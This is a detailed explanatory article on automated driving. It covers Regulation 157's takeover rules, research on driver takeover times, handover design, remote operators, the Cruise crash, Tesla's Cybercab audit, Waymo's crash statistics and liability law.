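| 0 s | 0 m | A visual signal, plus a sound or a signal the driver can feel |
| 4 s | 144 m | By now, a more urgent warning that the driver can feel |
| 10 s | 361 m | Earliest normal start of the automatic stop |
| 19 s | 524 m | Car at a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

The last row adds the braking distance to the first ten seconds:

$$36.1\times10+\frac{36.1^2}{2\times4}\approx 361+163=524\ \text{m}.$$

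The system should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² during this stop. When a limit is known in advance, the system must make the request early enough to stop before the limit even if the driver never responds. In this example, that means at least 524 metres before the stretch ends, or 687 metres if the car brakes at 2 m/s².

The system keeps driving during the request. It switches off when the driver steers, or when they brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. It may also switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and the car has confirmed that they are attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road. None of these checks can establish whether the driver has completed step 4, because a person can look at the road and hold the wheel without knowing that a motorcycle is coming up on the left.

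### What Regulation 157 requires

The regulation caps the speed at 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in its original version. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an automatic stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. This matters because a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle like the one the Mach-E hit in San Antonio. The car may still stop in its own lane if it has no safer place to go. It must turn on its hazard lights, and the driver cannot use the system again until they restart the car.

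At 130 km/h, the sensors must reliably detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, so the system has 20 metres, or just over half a second, to react. Unlike the cruise control in the San Antonio crash, it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it operates at. At up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing in front of it, but at higher speeds it only has to take steps to make a collision less likely.

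The car must also check that the driver is available. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. To count as available, the driver must have shown at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise, the car immediately warns the driver, and it issues a takeover request if the warning lasts 15 seconds.

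A driver who falls asleep just after passing these checks could therefore go undetected for 30 seconds, then sleep through the warning for 15 and the request for another 10 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover almost 2 km in those 55 seconds. This is acceptable as long as the system can go on driving, but it becomes dangerous if something else fails during that time, because the driver who needs to take over is asleep.

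Regulation 157 also gives the system more authority than Regulation 79 gives steering assistance. The driver can override the system, but the system may weaken or ignore an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision. This is reasonable at Level 3, because the system may have better information about the traffic than a driver who has just looked up from a film. A recorder must log each takeover request, the reason for it, and any driver input that the system suppressed, so that investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

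These requirements date from January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, which mainly cover electrical interference, data recording and lane changes. Their summaries indicate no changes to the speed cap, the warning times, the availability checks or the automatic stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another supplement, on using the system in more than one territory, is due for a vote in March 2027.

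A broader set of rules now exists alongside it. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them is Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a technology vendor, explains that the new framework separates systems that need a person on call from those that don't. Systems that need one must check that the person is ready before handing over control. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it is already approved under the new rules.

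### Which events leave ten seconds

The ten-second rule sets how long the system must normally wait for the driver before it begins to stop the car. It can't guarantee that the car is ten seconds away from the problem. At 130 km/h, a car covers the minimum sensor range of 150 metres in 4.2 seconds, so a ten-second warning has to come from another source, such as a map, a traffic report or longer-range sensors.

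| Event at 130 km/h | Likely warning | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Planned motorway exit | A minute or more | Driver takes over in good time |
| Rain that gradually gets heavier | Often more than 10 s | System slows down and calls the driver |
| Roadworks on a live map | More than 10 s | System calls the driver early |
| Roadworks missing from the map, first detected at 150 m | About 4 s | System slows or stops by itself |
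| Load falling from a lorry just ahead | 1–2 s | System brakes hard or swerves |
| Failure of one sensor | None, but the car may still be able to drive | System calls the driver and continues with its other sensors |
| Loss of power or brakes, or a burst tyre | None | System may start to stop at once, with whatever still works |

The warning times are estimates. Regulation 157 lists roadworks, bad weather and a falling load as unplanned events, and requires the system to request a takeover as soon as it detects one. In most of these cases, the driver takes over after the system has dealt with the immediate danger. A design that relies on the driver to avoid the fallen load is Level 2, even if its maker labels it differently.

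The regulation makes an exception for severe failures. It accepts that the system may not meet all its requirements after one, and lets it start the automatic stop immediately. Designers can make such failures less frequent by fitting a second power supply and a second way to steer and brake, but this adds cost to every car.

### How quickly people take over

Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from the request, or the event that calls for action, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, from different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

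The variation in takeover times depends largely on what the experimenters asked drivers to do. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers take longer when they are given more time because they can check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so, and conclude that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

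They also compared conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate a cause:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
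| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |

Each row with an asterisk is based on five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but choose to take over sooner.

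A driver who is holding a phone has to put it down before taking the wheel, whatever warning the car sounds. A film on a mounted screen leaves both hands free, and the car can switch it off. Regulation 157 requires this for the car's own screens, but the car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, also found that alerts shorten takeover time, by 64.7%. Head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, cut it by 14.8%. Takeover time also fell by 10.8% with each increase in traffic volume, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slowed takeovers. Traffic could have both effects, since it gives drivers more to check but also makes the situation feel more urgent, so designers shouldn't rely on either finding.

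An average of 2.72 seconds is well within the ten-second limit, but it is too slow for an obstacle first detected at 150 metres. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 98 metres before the driver acted. Even if it then braked hard, at 8 m/s², it would hit a stationary vehicle at almost 80 km/h, so the system has to start braking itself rather than wait for the driver.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

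Many studies stopped timing a takeover as soon as the driver had turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. The bend with a 400 m radius in the earlier examples needs at least 6 degrees at the steering wheel, so a driver could be counted as having taken over without steering enough to follow it.

Driving well also takes situation awareness, which de Winter and colleagues describe as perceiving the relevant things on the road, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. A driver with good awareness sees that a parked car's front wheels have turned and expects it to pull out. Researchers can test awareness by freezing a simulator and asking the driver about the surrounding traffic. They can also judge the driving itself by how hard the driver brakes and swerves, how well the car holds its lane and how close it comes to a collision.

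Drivers who take back control quickly may do it badly. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review they describe linked longer time budgets to slower but better takeovers, and concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, 10 seconds seemed adequate. Regulation 157 also allows 10 seconds, but this leaves little margin for a driver who is slow to understand a complicated scene.

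*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) examines the link between takeovers and crashes. Its statistical models were based on 753 simulated takeovers and then tested on 729 others, mostly from unrelated researchers. They predicted takeover time and the probability of a crash accurately, but predicted braking only moderately well. The time available, traffic density and previous practice had strong effects, while the driver's age and the task they had been doing had little effect.

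This suggests that giving drivers more time prevents more crashes than restricting what they do beforehand. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiments used to build the models were very similar, with two crashed vehicles blocking the lane in every one. Regulation 157 would require the car to stop for those vehicles by itself. The results therefore apply to systems that leave an emergency to the driver, and less to a routine handover at the end of a motorway.

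### What simulators cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. People in a simulator may respond more slowly than they would on a road because they know a crash won't hurt them, or faster because they know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen. Zhang and colleagues consider simulators more reliable for showing whether a change speeds people up or slows them down than for giving exact times.

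Repetition is another problem with the experiments. In 92 of them, the same people drove under more than one condition, and practice alone cut the average takeover time by a second. An owner whose car hands back control at the end of every traffic jam would also get plenty of practice, but only at easy handovers. The first urgent request might come after two years of ownership, late at night, when the driver is tired.

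Averages are also a poor guide to the drivers who matter most, those who respond slowly or not at all. The published averages leave out participants who never responded before the simulated collision. Experiments with slower averages also tend to have more variation between people, so a design that adds a second to the average may add several for the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish what time budget is safe. Researchers need records of individual takeovers on the road to establish that, including those in which the car had to stop by itself.

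### Ways to hand back control

The simplest handover is a sudden switch, in which the system drives until the driver takes over and then stops controlling the car. The driver only has to remember two states. Regulation 157 comes close to requiring this, because it forbids the car from changing automatically to adaptive cruise control or lane centring when the Level 3 system switches off. Emergency braking and stability control stay on. The disadvantage is that the driver has to take over the steering, the pedals and responsibility for the traffic at the same moment.

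In a staged return, the driver takes back the driving tasks one at a time. The driver might first watch the road while the system still drives, then take over steering, and finally speed. This gives the driver time to understand the traffic before having to act in it. But it also creates an intermediate state that looks just like Level 3 from the driver's seat yet requires constant supervision. The driver may then make what De Winter and colleagues call a mode error, acting in a way that suits one mode while the system is in another. For example, the driver might glance up, see the car steering normally and go back to watching a film. Such errors are more likely when a system has many modes and changes between them automatically.

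Germany and the UK nevertheless proposed in December 2025 that automated systems should be able to fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. This could be safer than a sudden switch if the car enters this intermediate stage only after the driver has put both hands on the wheel and watched the road for several seconds. Without those checks, a driver who was allowed to look away would become a Level 2 supervisor without noticing.

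In a gradual transfer of steering torque, the system's steering fades out as the driver takes over. Regulation 157 allows a limited form of this, in which a corrective steering function remains active and gradually reduces its support. In the earlier 400 m bend, a sudden loss of torque let the car drift 0.78 metres in one second. If the torque fades evenly over four seconds, and sideways acceleration falls in proportion, the car drifts about 7 centimetres after one second and half a metre after two. The driver feels the wheel start to need effort and has time to supply it.

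Fading helps less when the driver needs to do something different from the system. A driver who wants to swerve must push against the remaining torque, as van Dintel's participants sometimes had to. A routine handover probably works best if the fade begins only when the driver is holding the wheel and ends at once if they steer firmly. In an urgent handover, the system must finish avoiding the danger first. Few studies compare these methods directly, so a maker would have to test its own design with drivers who had really been looking away.

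### Level 3 cars on sale

Carmakers have sold Level 3 systems in small numbers and mostly for slow traffic. In Japan, Honda leased 100 Legend saloons from March 2021 with a system for motorway traffic jams. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in 2022 at up to 60 km/h and raised its limit to 95 km/h in 2025, while BMW introduced a 60 km/h system in its 7 Series in 2024. Mercedes-Benz also offered Drive Pilot in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). All of these limits are well below the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 has allowed since 2023.

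China was more cautious. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, one from Changan for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox for up to 80 km/h. The approvals covered only specific roads and fleets run by designated companies, so private buyers could not simply order the feature.

Mercedes-Benz has since left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it updated in January 2026, because demand was weak and the system was expensive. Its next major launch in Germany is a supervised system, "Level 2++". The German car-trade publication Autohaus reported in *Autonomes Fahren* on 23 November 2026 that Mercedes-Benz had won approval for the system, which will reach drivers in early 2027. Autohaus expects truly autonomous driving in private cars to take a while longer.

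Level 3 lets drivers use their travel time for other things, which no Level 2 system can do, however many roads it covers. But a feature that works only in motorway jams frees little time, and the buyer still pays for the extra sensors and the backup steering and brakes. The maker is also responsible for the driving while the system is on. A Level 2++ system avoids much of that cost and liability, and it can also work in the city.

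Drivers might still buy a system that worked at 130 km/h, even though systems limited to 60 or 95 km/h have sold poorly. It could free most of a three-hour motorway journey for reading or work. But it would also have to find a safe place to stop from 130 km/h whenever the driver failed to respond, and a system that could do that every time would no longer need a driver on call.

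## Full control with no driver in the vehicle

Besides steering and braking, drivers notice a burning smell or a pull to one side, press harder when the brakes feel weak, and decide where to stop when something breaks. In a Level 4 car the system has to do these jobs too, using whatever still works after the fault.

### Faults and backups

A car detects most of its faults by comparing the steering angle it requested with the measured angle, the predicted deceleration with the actual deceleration, and each sensor's readings of the road with those of the other sensors. Its computers also exchange regular signals and treat a missing signal as a failure.

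Steering and braking need backups because a car that has lost either can't control where it stops. A typical design has two steering motors, or one motor with two sets of windings, and two brake units, each with its own controller and power supply. The backup has to take over quickly. In the earlier example of a bend with a 400 m radius taken at 25 m/s, a car that loses its steering torque drifts less than 1 cm in a tenth of a second, but 0.78 m in one second.

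The backup may be weaker than the main unit. If the backup brakes decelerate the car at only 4 m/s² instead of 8, stopping from 100 km/h takes 96 metres instead of 48. The car therefore has to slow down and leave a longer gap as soon as the main unit fails.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, because the car hardly ever uses it. Suppose each of two brake units fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If the car tests the backup every 10 hours, both units will be out of action together about once in 20 million hours. If it tests the backup only every 1,000 hours, this will happen about once in 200,000 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have one total brake failure in almost two years with the 10-hour tests, and about one a week with the 1,000-hour tests. These figures assume that the units fail independently, which they won't if they share a battery,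 a connector or a software bug.

### Choosing where to stop

A damaged car can stop in its lane, pull over, or drive on to a safer place. Stopping in lane is the quickest and needs the least equipment, but it leaves an obstacle in traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must steer across other road users' paths. Driving on can lead to the best stopping place, but it relies on the damaged car for the longest time.

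If one of a car's two brake units fails on a motorway 2 km before an exit, the car needs two minutes to reach the exit at 60 km/h. If the remaining unit fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of it failing on the way is about 1 in 300,000, so driving to the exit is probably much safer than stopping in a live lane. With a battery fire, two minutes is far too long to keep driving.

| Situation | Usually the best choice | Danger of the alternatives |
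|---|---|---|
| Someone may be under the car or touching it | Stop at once and stay still | Any movement could drag them |
| Car can no longer detect what is around it | Stop in lane, braking gently | It could steer into something |
| One brake unit fails on a motorway | Pull over or take the next exit | Traffic could hit it from behind |
| Fault on a railway crossing | Drive clear, then stop | A train could hit it |
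| Lost contact with remote staff | Drive on to a good place to pull over | It could block a junction |

A minimal risk condition is the best stop available in the circumstances, and a car that always makes the same kind of stop will sometimes make the wrong one. Companies mostly prefer to get the vehicle out of traffic. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told a US senator that its vehicles make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if remote staff do not answer a request (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless taxis, gave the senator similar answers about lost connections.

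### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but could not avoid her, and stopped with her underneath.

The car then moved off again to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and seriously injuring her. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to clear the lane after that kind of impact.

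The steering, motor and brakes carried out the software's commands, so more backup hardware would not have helped. The failure was in the software, which chose a stopping place before locating the woman. A human driver who has just hit someone would normally keep the car still and get out to look. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that the cars would stay still after certain collisions.

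Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed the accusation, but two days later it stopped driverless operations across the US. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

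Driverless cars are still commonly designed to pull over after a crash. Waymo's cars pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not remote staff have confirmed it, according to Waymo's letter to the senator. This keeps a damaged car from causing a second crash, but it is safe only if the car can first rule out that someone is underneath or trapped against it.

### Who sends the steering and brake commands

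People outside the vehicle can play three roles. In remote monitoring, they watch the fleet and may call for help, but do not send the car anything that affects its path. In remote assistance, they give the car information, permission or a suggested path, and the car works out its own steering and brake commands. In remote driving, a person sends those commands, so someone in an office is driving the car. Staff may switch between roles during one call. Zoox's staff, for example, monitor the fleet and give guidance when a car asks for it.

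#### Waymo's remote staff

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle it might go around, it sends a request to an available remote assistance agent. The car keeps driving or waits, then accepts or rejects the agent's answer. Replies take seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the situation before one arrives. In one case Waymo describes, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

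Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any one time as of 17 February 2026. According to its letter, the fleet has over 3,000 vehicles, or at least 43 for each agent on duty. About half the agents are in the Philippines. The rest are in Arizona and Michigan, and they include all the agents who handle collisions and other complex events.

These numbers also limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's taxis make more than 400,000 paid trips in that time. Even if the agents did nothing else, they would have less than 1 minute 50 seconds for each trip, so they clearly aren't driving the cars remotely. They could be answering a question or two on every trip, but Waymo does not publish how often they do so.

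The ratio of remote agents to cars works only while requests come at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm, and a surge in these requests had caused delays. An operator therefore has to plan for peak as well as average demand.

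Waymo has built one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can move it forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

#### Tesla's remote staff

Tesla's remote staff can give advice, change the vehicle's path and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla told the senator in its letter that this lets it move a car from a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The staff work in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California, but Tesla did not say how many there are.

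Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In Austin in July 2025, an operator took over after the safety monitor behind the wheel asked for help, then sped up and drove over a kerb into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A second crash followed in Austin in January 2026. In May, an operator helping a car leave a dead-end road in Houston drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

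Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive remotely, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the three crashes. The speed cap limits the harm, because a car at 10 mph has 16% of the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. But remote driving is most useful in places that the automation could not handle, where a person looking through cameras is also likely to struggle.

### What a quarter of a second costs

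A car at 25 mph (40 km/h) travels 11.2 metres a second. If a remote command takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the car goes

$$11.2\times0.25 = 2.8\ \text{m}$$

before the command takes effect. The remote driver's picture of the road also takes time to arrive, so a delay of 0.25 seconds each way costs twice the distance.

| Speed | Command delayed by 0.25 s | Picture and command delayed by 0.25 s each |
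|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| 25 mph | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| 65 mph | 7.3 m | 14.5 m |

If the remote driver also takes one second to react, a car going 25 mph travels 16.8 metres before it starts to brake, and then needs another 7.8 metres for a hard stop. The connection could also drop out completely. A car driven remotely in traffic therefore still needs to be able to stop itself.

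*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the seven companies that answered the senator's questions in February and March 2026. Average one-way delays ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, with worst cases of up to half a second. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. No research or federal standard has set a comparable limit for remote assistance. Markey's office objects to Waymo's overseas centres partly because their median delay is 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds at its US centres.

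Another tenth of a second hardly matters for advice that takes several seconds to prepare. The car has to check the advice against current traffic anyway, since a cyclist could travel 20 metres while an agent thinks. Markey's office has a better objection in an NTSB case, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a path with a cyclist in it because its own sensors can detect the cyclist. But if a car needs a remote worker to tell it whether a bus is loading children, its software could not settle the question itself, so it is poorly placed to catch a wrong answer. Unless both possible answers are safe to act on, the remote worker has real authority over the car, even without touching its controls.

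None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey's office announced plans for a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delay, and reporting.

### The Cybercab: no wheel and no pedals

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of Cybercabs were on the streets. Riders can request a stop but can't drive the car.

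Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes two ways to end a ride early. The rider can press a Stop button between the ceiling lights, or request a stop on the touchscreen or in the app, and the car pulls over as soon as it safely can. Pulling the door lever fully upwards opens the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane, although at high speed it may pull over instead. Tesla says to use the lever only if there is imminent danger or the car has not responded to the button. The rider can influence the kind of stop, but the car carries it out.

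#### What riders lose and gain

A rider who sees floodwater that the sensors have missed can't steer away from it, and stopping may leave the car in the water. Police and firefighters also have no driver to direct. Sandy Times, a small outlet, reports that a Waymo got stuck for about 30 minutes when police sent drivers the wrong way down a freeway to escape a wildfire. Remote staff couldn't fix the problem, so an officer got in and drove the car away.

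The Cybercab has a partial substitute for a steering wheel, a joystick on its touchscreen. Emergency workers can ask Tesla support to unlock it, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). This requires a phone call and a working screen, either of which may be hard to get in a wildfire.

Removing the controls also gives riders some protection, because they can't knock the wheel while asleep, grab it in a panic or try to drive home drunk. Investigators never have to work out whether a passenger was driving. Most taxi riders also lose less than it seems, since someone in the back seat of a Waymo can't reach the pedals anyway. Removing the controls is reasonable if the car can drive or stop safely after nearly any fault, and if someone can move it quickly when it gets stuck.

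#### The certification audit

Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard, as US carmakers do. On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an audit of that claim, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) identifies the main issue as how far the certification depends on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply to a car like this.

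One of those standards requires a foot control for the brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, including one about the foot control, and required it to answer under oath. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked its entire response confidential.

In 2022, Zoox made a similar argument for its own taxi without manual controls. It spent about two years in a standoff with NHTSA before agreeing to seek an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. The exemption limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year, while Tesla would face no cap if its certification stands (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026).

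NHTSA agrees that some of the rules are out of date. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency announced a plan to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. But NHTSA insists that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them.

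The audit will not establish whether the Cybercab drives well. Having a legal brake pedal does not determine how good a car's brakes are or whether it stops at red lights. NHTSA is developing separate performance requirements for how automated vehicles behave in traffic.

### How safe driverless cars have been

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driving seat. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

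| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's crash data comes from the reports it must send to NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police records and estimates of distance driven by passenger vehicles, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

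The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Even a true rate high enough to produce nine such crashes over this distance would be about 84% below the human rate. The count may be incomplete, because Waymo leaves out a crash until it has the police report.

Almost half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions with other vehicles at junctions, which fell from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end crashes, which can happen even to a car waiting at a red light, fell only from an expected 169 to 88 and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

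The comparison has other limits:

- The human benchmark excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about safety there.
- Average drivers include people who are drunk or in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat.
- At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance. That is too few for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes.
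- Waymo did the analysis itself, although outsiders can check its crash reports.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on the second point. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. In that study, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

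These results don't apply to other companies. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, studies of crash rates need mileage data, so they can cover only operators that publish it. A Tesla and a Waymo may both have an empty driver's seat, but they have different sensors, software and remote staff.

### Who answers for the driving in law

With no driver on board, the law has to assign the driver's duties to someone else. These duties are paying for damage, answering for traffic offences and keeping the vehicle safe to use, and the law can assign each to a different party.

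| Place | Main rules | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company, usually the maker or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator looks after journeys with no responsible person on board. |
| Germany | Autonomous driving law of 2021 | The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage and must provide a technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres or shut the vehicle down from a distance. |
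| California | State permits and a 2024 law on traffic violations | The manufacturer holds the permit. Since July 2026, police can send it a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. |
| China | City rules, such as Shenzhen's of 2022 | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays when the car is at fault, and can then claim from the maker if a defect was the cause. |

The British law departs most from earlier law, because a passenger can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 the government planned to allow trial passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the law fully into force in the second half of 2027. Germany requires a named technical supervisor, who isn't the vehicle's driver and doesn't have to watch it constantly. It has regulated remote driving separately since December 2025.

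Unlike a speeding ticket, California's notice carries no automatic fine. It gives the state a record to use when it reviews a company's permit, which may matter more to the company than a fine of a few hundred dollars.

The UN's Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, from June 2026, covers vehicle approval and leaves liability to each country. New UN regulations normally take effect six months after formal notification, so this one will probably take effect in early 2027. Makers will have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), pass an audit of how they manage safety, submit to tests, and report problems once the vehicles are in use. The US does not apply these regulations, but it takes part in a parallel agreement under which countries adopt global rules through their own lawmaking.

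### From watching a car to supervising a fleet

An agent looking after 43 cars can't prevent a mistake by braking, as a Level 2 driver can, and nor can a regulator. They have to find patterns across many vehicles and change what the whole fleet does.

A fleet provides far more evidence of faults than any single car. If a fault appears once in 10 million miles, an ordinary owner will probably never encounter it. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would encounter the fault about every two and a half weeks. One software update can then correct every car, but a bad update can also reach them all, so there is good reason to release changes to a few vehicles first.

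The company needs an approval in Europe or a permit in California before its fleet carries anyone. Audits can then check whether it operates as it claims. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and checked, among other things, whether agents were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them. Such an audit can examine training, staffing and records, but it gives only limited assurance about what will happen when a vehicle reaches an unusual junction.

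Regulators can also restrict the fleet to certain roads or weather, order a recall, or suspend it. California suspended all of Cruise's driverless cars after one crash because they shared the software that was at fault. Identical software makes it reasonable to suspend a whole fleet, whereas it would be absurd to ban every human driver who had attended the same driving school as one who crashed. However, a suspension also removes cars from places where they may have been driving more safely than people.

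Regulators need companies to disclose the miles driven, the crashes, the interventions by remote staff and the software version in use, and they need a way to check this information. Cruise's false report shows why they can't rely on a company's word alone. Confidentiality can protect real trade secrets, but if a company also withholds basic rates from the public, such as crashes per mile, outsiders can't judge whether the regulator is doing its job.

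Sometimes the first evidence of a possible fault comes from outside the company. In September 2026, a member of the public asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on 9 October, covering an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. A police officer could stop one speeding car, but preventing the others from speeding would require a change to the software or its speed-limit data.
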